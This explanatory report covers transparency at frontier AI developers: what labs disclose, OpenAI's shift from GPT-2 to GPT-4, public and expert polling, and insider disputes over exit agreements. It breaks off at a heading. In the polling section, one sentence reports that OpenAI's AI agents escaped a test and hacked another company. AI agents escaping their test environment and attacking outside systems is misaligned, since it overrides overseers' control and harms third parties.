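# Secretive AI developers: public concern, competitive pressure and the evidence on lab transparency

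## What AI developers can disclose, and how the leading ones became more closed

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Few companies try to train the most capable ones, because doing so takes so much data and computing power. Those that do are usually called frontier developers, or labs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples from March 2025. These companies publish only some of what they know about their models. Transparency means that a developer discloses how it builds, tests, uses and governs its models.

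A common fear is that a handful of AI companies are building something very powerful in secret, and that they care more about speed and profit than about ethics. This fear combines three claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

- Developers are secretive, in that they withhold things outsiders have good reason to want to know.
- Developers disregard ethics, in that they accept harms or risks to other people which a more careful company would not.
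- Competition makes developers both more secretive and less careful.

The claim about competition is the hardest to check because it concerns causes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe one way it could work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A developer has to judge whether its own product is too risky to sell while also pursuing speed and market position, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

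### Why secrecy and disregard for ethics come apart

According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the index scores developers on how much they tell the public and deliberately excludes corporate responsibility. A company that discloses paying its workers less than a living wage still earns the point for disclosing it.

Stability AI is probably the closest real example of an open but careless developer. It let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, liked to tease OpenAI for being closed. But Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* that a group of artists was suing over Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The artists alleged that the companies had used a dataset covering billions of internet images, including work by people who had neither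 consented nor been paid. Stability AI also first offered the model on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Allegations in a lawsuit are not findings, and a careful company can suffer a leak, so this evidence does not establish that Stability AI was careless. Either way, letting everyone download a model does not address an artist's objection to its training data.

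In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it worried about misuse. It used the time to study the risks with outside researchers.

Secrecy still matters to the question of ethics because outsiders can't confirm that a closed company is behaving well, even if it is. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who see only what a company publishes can rarely tell under exactly what conditions it ran a test, or whether it softened or left out a bad result.

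### What there is to disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups possible disclosures by stage: what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it.

Training data belongs to the earliest stage, and a developer can say whether it came from the public web, licensed material, its customers' conversations, people paid to write examples or text generated by another model. It can also name its main sources of each kind and say how it compensated the owners of licensed material. Disclosures about compute, the hardware and processing used in training, often include energy use. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but in 2025 it stopped disclosing these figures.

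Developers are more willing to publish test results, which cover what a model can do and what harm it might help someone cause. These scores are hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how it ran the tests and what it did about test questions that appeared in the training data. If a model trained on the questions, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from, say, helping with a cyberattack. There is a fairly good argument for withholding some details of these safeguards, since a complete description would also help people who want to get round them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model in making chemical or biological weapons.

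Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will appear first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. They reason that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and that a model able to do part of their work helps to build the next model faster. The leading company would then pull further ahead, and might eventually gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling access. They also acknowledge that outsiders know little about current internal use, so their argument is more a forecast from incentives than a description of practice. The law is part of the reason outsiders know so little, since most duties to disclose begin only when a company releases a system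 externally (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

Finally, developers can disclose incidents and governance. Incidents are failures of a model or of a company's controls, and a developer can say what happened, whom it affected and when the company found out. Governance covers who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and what rule they apply.

Developers publish much of this information in two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a policy that applies across a developer's models and sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California has since written both into law. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a system card can satisfy the state's requirement to publish a transparency report.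 Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another firm, describes the "AI framework" in which certain developers must set out how they govern and reduce risks.

### Who gets to see it

A company can withhold information from the public but still report it in confidence to a regulator, or give access on agreed terms to a vetted outsider, such as a university group or a testing organisation. Calling a developer transparent therefore means little unless we know who it shares information with.

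Anyone can criticise a public disclosure, but Brundage and colleagues do not think public disclosure can be enough. Some details should stay confidential, others take expertise to interpret, and readers have reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. They propose that auditors examine the non-public material and give a full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in whether companies give testers access. However, they openly acknowledge weaknesses in the current arrangements. Access usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the testing and the publication of the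 results.

In third-party evaluation, people outside a company test its models or practices. They can measure a capability, such as how good a model is at finding security flaws, or verify a claim, such as the company's statement of how much compute a training run used. A tester who can measure well may still lack the access needed to verify. An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer, rather than access to one model before release, and could therefore examine internal deployment as well.

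Stix and colleagues want companies to write a system card before they use a highly advanced model internally, and to share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. This would not directly inform the public. Bommasani and colleagues call for whistleblower protection as well as public reporting and outside testing, so that employees could reveal information that a company has not chosen to disclose.

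### From model cards to the GPT-4 report

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the idea of publishing a standard document with each model. Most of the team worked at Google. They were concerned that organisations were using machine learning in hiring, medicine and policing with very little documentation, and that systematic errors were discovered only after the models were in use. They gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that a commercial face recognition system could not detect her face. She went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

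Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a model card be one or two pages long and have nine sections, including intended uses and ethical considerations. The card would mainly report test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as age together with skin type. It required much less information about how a developer had built the model. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might be unable to provide its training data, but in that case they wanted at least some details of what the data contained. They also wrote that the card should not be taken as a demand to reveal proprietary training techniques. The proposal therefore allowed milder forms of the omissions that critics later found in the documentation of GPT-4.

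OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 two weeks after that conference. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, impersonations and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. The decision also broke with custom. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote the day after the announcement that AI researchers were usually extremely open about sharing trained models. He reported that academic specialists in language processing had mostly reacted badly, and that some thought OpenAI was seeking media attention.

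OpenAI's actions over the following months are the best reason for calling it careful. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI employees, describes them. The company released the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) to 1.5 billion. It made agreements with four outside institutions, which studied how people respond to machine-written text, how terrorists might use the model, what biases it had and whether software could detect its output. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found no direct misuse but some discussion of it, which had declined by May.

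It is hard to say what the delay achieved. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence of how dangerous the largest one was, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that monitoring forums would miss skilled groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2 on their own. Still, even while OpenAI withheld the full model, outsiders could learn how large it was, how many web pages OpenAI had trained it on (8 million) and how the company had chosen them, which was by following links in Reddit posts that had at least three points of approval from users.

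Four years later, OpenAI published almost nothing of this sort about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes pages of exam results, among them a simulated bar exam on which the model scored around the top tenth of test takers. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on a mix of public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The report did include a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cybersecurity, and OpenAI planned to share technical details with further third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The decision is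 strong evidence that OpenAI was secretive towards the public, but weak evidence about whether it was acting ethically.

OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and then chief scientist, told The Verge in an interview quoted by Mollman that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became more capable, and he called the company's earlier belief in openness flatly wrong. In a talk that appeared the following month, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that open models keep power from concentrating among those who build them, but thought it would be irresponsible to release powerful future ones. Mollman speculates that legal liability over copyrighted training data may also have been a motive, though Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether OpenAI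 could rule out pirated material. His remark about competition deserves some weight because he was an insider and it did not flatter his employer. But it concerns one decision at one company, and it supports only the claim that competition makes developers secretive, not that it makes them careless.

Other developers became more closed as well. Of the six companies that Wan and colleagues have scored in every edition of their index, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. The 2025 edition still listed Meta as a developer of open models, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download and run such a model without learning what its developer trained it on, and all three companies disclosed relatively little.

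### Which evidence can answer what

Opinion surveys can show who fears the companies and what they fear, though most respondents know no more than anyone else about what happens inside a lab. Expert surveys draw on more knowledge. Employees see the work first-hand, but few speak publicly, and those who do are self-selected. Race models, which are formal models of competing developers who each trade caution against the chance of finishing first, can examine whether competition should be expected to reward haste, but their answers are only as good as their assumptions. Company documents let readers compare what a developer promised with what it later did, which bears on good faith as well as secrecy. A scored index combines indicators, which are single criteria such as whether a company discloses its training compute. An index of disclosure measures secrecy and very little else. Incident records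 show what failed and how long the disclosure lag was, meaning the time between an incident, or its discovery by the developer, and the date on which those affected or the public heard of it. Legal disclosures and outside inspections can reveal what companies would not have volunteered. Experiments are the most direct test of whether disclosure itself changes anyone's trust or conduct, since they can vary disclosure and hold other things fixed.

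## Opinion surveys: what the public fears about the companies

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), a national poll of adults, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% wanted to make AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Given four views on the pace of development, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

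A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month dealt more directly with the companies' conduct. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to keep AI from seriously harming society. When made to choose between two national goals, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

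The largest survey comes from one of the companies. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask nearly 52,000 people which institutions they trusted to make decisions about developing and using AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Since fewer than half trusted even the experts, some of the distrust of AI companies is probably a reluctance to trust anyone with these decisions.

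Quinnipiac had also run a longer poll in March 2026. The full question wording is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Method | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Live telephone interviews, numbers dialled at random | The university |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 points | Live telephone interviews, numbers dialled at random | The university |
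| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days ending 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults, ±3 points | Online | Reuters, a news agency |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, ±0.6 points | Online, from YouGov's panel | Anthropic, an AI developer |

The sample size for Quinnipiac's September poll comes from *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, 최's article on the poll for the South Korean news site Newspim.

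Anthropic's sample is about forty times as large as the others, which reduces chance error but doesn't correct for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. YouGov's weighting only partly corrects for those differences. Quinnipiac dials numbers at random, so people who would never join a panel have some chance of being called. It's reassuring that the two methods lead to the same broad conclusion.

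Timing could also have affected the answers. Both September polls came after a series of public warnings from inside the industry, and OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some people may simply have been agreeing with what they had just heard. But trust in AI companies was already very low in Anthropic's survey, which ended in December 2025, months before these events.

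### Businesses that use AI and companies that build it

Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether businesses were "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". Seventy-six percent thought they were not, 12% thought they were and 11% had no opinion. The 76% figure looks most like a public complaint about secrecy, but the question was about businesses' use of AI, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans consider AI labs secretive.

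Some people who answered no to that question may have been thinking of a bank that uses AI to assess loans, or a shop whose chatbot passes for a person. Those businesses haven't trained a foundation model, and the obvious remedy is for them to tell their customers they are using AI. Others may have been thinking of OpenAI and its training data. The 76% includes both groups. The preceding question was about AI that reads medical scans, which probably led people to think of organisations that use AI rather than those that develop it. The result is therefore decent evidence that people want openness about AI in general, but weak evidence that they think the labs are secretive.

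The same caution applies to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), in which 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly.

Two questions later, Quinnipiac asked whether "people or organizations that represent your interests" were leading AI development. Only 5% thought so, 47% thought not, and 46% chose the third answer, that they didn't know enough to say. In September, when people were asked about the leaders of AI companies, only about 2% gave no opinion. The questions differ, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it suggests that many people will express distrust when asked for an opinion and say they don't know enough when offered that answer.

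Offering a middle option can matter as much. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm. Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that AI did equal amounts of good and harm. In that poll, 52% chose the middle option and 39% chose more harm. Quoting only one of these polls could make Americans look mostly hostile to AI or mostly undecided.

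Other findings are much less sensitive to wording. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos got a similar split without singling out countries like China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 최 also reported that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Many people evidently want both, which forced-choice questions do not show.

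Some wording is plainly leading. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples in the question. Sixty-three percent answered yes, according to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). The 17% who answered no are perhaps more surprising, since respondents were asked only whether dangerous uses were possible and had just read examples.

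### Questions about secrecy and ethics

Pollsters have rarely asked about secrecy itself. No major poll seems to have covered whether people believe labs are hiding powerful models, or whether they know a company may use a model internally before releasing it.

The closest survey is *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) by Verasight, a polling firm. It asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 about a rule that would make AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Eighty-nine percent supported the rule, including 55% who supported it strongly, and 11% opposed it. Strong support was higher among people aged 65 and over (63%) than among those under 30 (47%). Overall, 89% also wanted a third party to review such systems before deployment.

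Still, people can support a rule without suspecting that anyone is breaking it, just as they can want every restaurant inspected without thinking that the one they eat at is dirty. Verasight's disclosure question also seems to have given people no way to decline, since the answers add up to 100% without anyone unsure. And the question mentioned no drawback, such as the risk that a published result might help someone misuse a model. I expect support would fall somewhat if it did, though probably not below half.

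Verasight also asked about the motives behind the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, which bears on the charge that the companies disregard ethics. The largest group, 43%, thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% were unsure or lacked the information to judge.

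In California Insider's reader poll *Should All Information Be Open to the Public?*, 99% of respondents wanted AI companies to disclose when their systems block, hide or label content. However, the publication's readers are not a representative sample of the public, and the question was about hiding content from users, not hiding a model.

Polls about ethics or trust in AI often measure opinions of the technology, not the companies. *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. A person could believe that and still think well of the engineers. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, but someone might distrust a chatbot because it makes things up, regardless of their opinion of the company that made it.

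### Who paid for the polls

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in what the public thinks. But it had little to gain from reporting that people trust AI companies less than any other institution it asked about, which makes the 15% figure more believable. Its finding that 71% want the government involved in developing and regulating AI calls for a bit more caution, because the same announcement promotes Anthropic's own policy proposals, including mandatory independent testing. Polls by others still support that finding. In March, for example, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI.

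Several other polls come from groups that campaign for tighter control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a later Bryson Gillette study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A campaigning sponsor does not make the results wrong, but it can choose what to ask and which answers to publicise, and a word like "superintelligent" sounds more frightening than "AI".

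The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tries to address this kind of doubt. The institute, another advocacy group, gave voters several sets of policy options and reports that they chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were offered, whatever the alternative. Varying the options is a sensible way to test for wording effects, although the institute wrote all the versions itself.

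A group can also choose which of other people's polls to cite. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* introduces a memo of polling results with an attack on the companies' lobbying. Such a memo could give a lopsided impression even if every figure in it were accurate. For instance, the Economist/YouGov poll that Weimer described also had a more hopeful result. The largest group of respondents, 28%, expected AI to affect their own lives somewhat positively.

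Surveys sponsored by a university, a news agency and Fox News all found large majorities for putting safety ahead of speed. These sponsors have no common stake in the answer, so sponsor bias is less of a concern for this main finding.

### Is trust falling?

No survey has tracked trust in the labs themselves over a long period. Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Anthropic treats its survey as a baseline for later ones. Existing trend data cover businesses or AI as a whole.

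In Gallup's surveys, the share of people with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Gallup does not consider this a large decline, and trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell more among people aged 18 to 29. The share with at least some trust dropped from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

Views of AI's effects have also become more negative, but by how much depends on the starting date. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In Gallup's longer series, the share seeing more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the recent rise returned it roughly to its 2023 level.

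The events of summer 2026 had little effect on these numbers. Quinnipiac's figure in September was 53%, about the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest yet, but each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the change could easily be chance.

On regulation, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 58% thought the government had not gone far enough and 21% thought it had gone too far. In early 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little. The two organisations asked different questions, so the seven-point difference can't be read as a rise. Quinnipiac asked the same question twice and got 69% in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026, about the smallest rise that polls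 of this size can detect.

### Britain and other countries

British opinion of the companies is also poor. In a YouGov survey, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. The figure was 52% for arms manufacturers, 50% for Big Tech and 64% for social media companies. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, as YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* notes. AI companies therefore have a worse reputation than the technology industry in general, but the comparison doesn't show why. A person might dislike them for taking artists' work, threatening jobs or using too much electricity, without ever having thought about secrecy.

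Opinion varied much more with use of AI than with party or gender. YouGov concludes that the more Britons use AI, the likelier they are to think well of AI companies. Daily users were the only group with more favourable (41%) than unfavourable (34%) views, while 76% of people who never used AI were unfavourable. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike the companies also have a reason to avoid their products, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. A similar pattern appears in the United States, where Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 adults who should oversee AI. Among daily users, 29% chose an industry coalition, compared with 18% of adults overall.

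Researchers at King's College London found that two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Quinnipiac found higher support, 86%, for independent safety standards, but close regulation is a stronger demand, so the gap may have little to do with national differences.

Elsewhere people are often more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several surveys covering more than 30 countries, including the Ipsos AI Monitor and a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In most of these countries, majorities think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, although nervousness is growing. Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans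 and Europeans are more sceptical. These results concern AI and governments, so they don't show whether people in Southeast Asia trust the labs, but they do make it risky to treat American polls as world opinion.

### How the fear compares with fears about jobs

Americans worry about jobs at least as much as anything else about AI. Anthropic gave people a list of 20 possible harms, and job loss came first at 64%, ahead of becoming unable to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But the fear is mostly about other people's jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, while only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

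In some polls, other concerns rank about as high as jobs or slightly higher. Jobs were voters' second-biggest worry, just behind whether they could trust and rely on the models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

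Pollsters usually ask about distrust of the companies separately, so it is hard to place in these rankings. The harms that Anthropic names in its summary do not include corporate secrecy or misconduct. They do include criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, which worried more people than AI "going rogue". Quinnipiac similarly found in September that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Quinnipiac did not specify whether those humans were criminals, governments or the companies themselves.

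Open-ended questions avoid some of this, since people have to name the worry themselves. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults. The largest group (33%) were concerned about AI but had mixed feelings, and their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Secrecy was not among those worries, though a few people remarked, without prompting, that even the builders of AI did not seem to feel in control of it. The worry about regulation may also partly reflect distrust of the companies. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed about its own poll, complained that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

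Surveys can also make people trade one concern off against another. Just Capital, which surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, has done this for a list of AI issues using Max-Diff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from small sets. A similar survey that included secrecy, unsafe haste and job losses would show how people rank them, and it would not be expensive to run.

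### How firmly people hold these views, and whether they are right

In September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, which sounds like strong distrust. Anthropic, however, counted people as worried about a harm if they chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale, so its 64% for job loss includes people who were only slightly worried.

People's use of AI does not show how serious their fears are either. The share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while views of AI worsened. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the British public uses AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. The fear might be shallow. Or people might find the products useful, or encounter AI through an employer or a search engine, and would still vote for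 stricter rules.

Many people also have no opinion when asked about a specific case. Verasight asked adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Among all respondents, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

People who feel better informed about AI are more distrustful, at least in the United States. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 64% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI thought the people leading its development did not represent their interests. Of those who said they knew hardly anything, 29% thought so and 69% said they did not know enough to say. This suggests that the distrust does not come from ignorance alone. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who knows a lot about AI may still not know how a lab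 tests its models or what it keeps secret, so even a belief that nearly everyone shares about what the companies are doing could be wrong.

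## Expert surveys and testimony from inside the companies

AI experts are much more hopeful about the technology than the public is, but they distrust the companies almost as much. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 US adults and the other of 1,013 experts living in the US. Fifty-five percent of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public.

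| | US adults | All experts | Experts at universities | Experts at private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% | 45% | 54% |

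Most of the experts expected AI to be good for the country, so dislike of AI alone is less likely to explain their distrust of AI companies than the public's.

Stanford's AI Index found that experts and the public disagreed about nearly everything in AI's future, except that AI would hurt elections and personal relationships, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*. But in Pew's surveys, both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public), and both worried more about too little regulation than too much. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's science and society research, told 80,000 Hours that experts and the public distrust both the government and the companies, which leaves no obvious candidate to regulate AI.

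The experts' answers depended heavily on where they worked. People in industry may know something reassuring that academics don't, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to take jobs at them. The term "private company" covers many businesses besides the frontier labs, since Pew recruited partly from conferences on finance and healthcare. Pew's question also combined developing AI with using it.

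The sample has other weaknesses. Pew Research Center (2025) listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and emailed about 7,900 of them. So few replied at first that Pew rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card, but the final response rate was only 12%. Forty percent of respondents were students. Pew could not weight the answers because nobody has a reliable census of AI experts. The four-point difference from the public could easily come from who chose to reply. The expert figures are also two years old. According to The Next Web, Pew's 2026 survey of the public again found that 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, while the share with little or no confidence in government regulation had risen to 67%.

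### What researchers think about risk, pace and openness

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the group's 2024 survey. The surveys cover when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be. The answers can show how much is at stake if a company is careless, but not whether any company is careless.

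The group's previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, shows why a single summary of expert opinion can mislead. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, a question related to racing but not directly about it.

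A much smaller survey covered what labs should do. AI governance researchers invited 92 people from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. *Coordinated Pausing* cites the survey's finding that 98% of respondents wanted labs to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that 93% wanted development to pause if a lab found sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey also found 98% support for third-party audits of models. The researchers probably invited people who already took these risks seriously, but such wide agreement on outside checks is still striking in a group that included lab staff. These checks would reduce a developer's secrecy towards vetted outsiders, though not necessarily towards the public.

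A confidential survey could ask lab employees whether their employer conceals risks or skips tests. Without one, most of what outsiders learn from employees comes from those who decide to speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to speak out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

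Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He accepted that the provision should never have been in its documents, and said he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman in 2023, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature makes his claim not to have known harder to accept, but doesn't disprove it, because executives do sign papers without reading every clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual.

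This is the best-documented insider allegation, because outsiders could read the terms and the company conceded the main point. It is direct evidence of secrecy. It is less clear whether the agreements hid any dangerous conduct, but because of them, former employees' silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

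Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said that the company had begun removing the terms and that former employees who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. OpenAI's agreements were considerably harsher because they reportedly threatened employees' vested equity.

### Jan Leike and the "Right to Warn" letter

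Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in the same month as Piper's report. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The complaint about computing power is more useful than most insider criticism because it could be checked against company records. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution, although he might equally have chosen Anthropic because he believed his own criticism of OpenAI.

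In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". The New York Post (2024) counted 11 signers from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, so the letter is much better evidence about that company than about the other two. Six signers stayed anonymous, according to The Hill.

The signers argued that companies held important information about risks that they had little obligation to share, and that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They wanted companies to give up agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, allow open criticism as long as it did not reveal trade secrets, and promise not to retaliate. They thought ordinary whistleblower law would not be enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what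 worried them was legal.

OpenAI's exit agreements support the signers' complaint about confidentiality. The signers also suspected that companies might be failing to deal with serious risks, but they cited no specific incident that anyone could check. That may be because they had none, or because describing one would have broken the agreements they were objecting to. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and did not release products until it had the necessary safeguards. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees.

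### "Pacing the Frontier"

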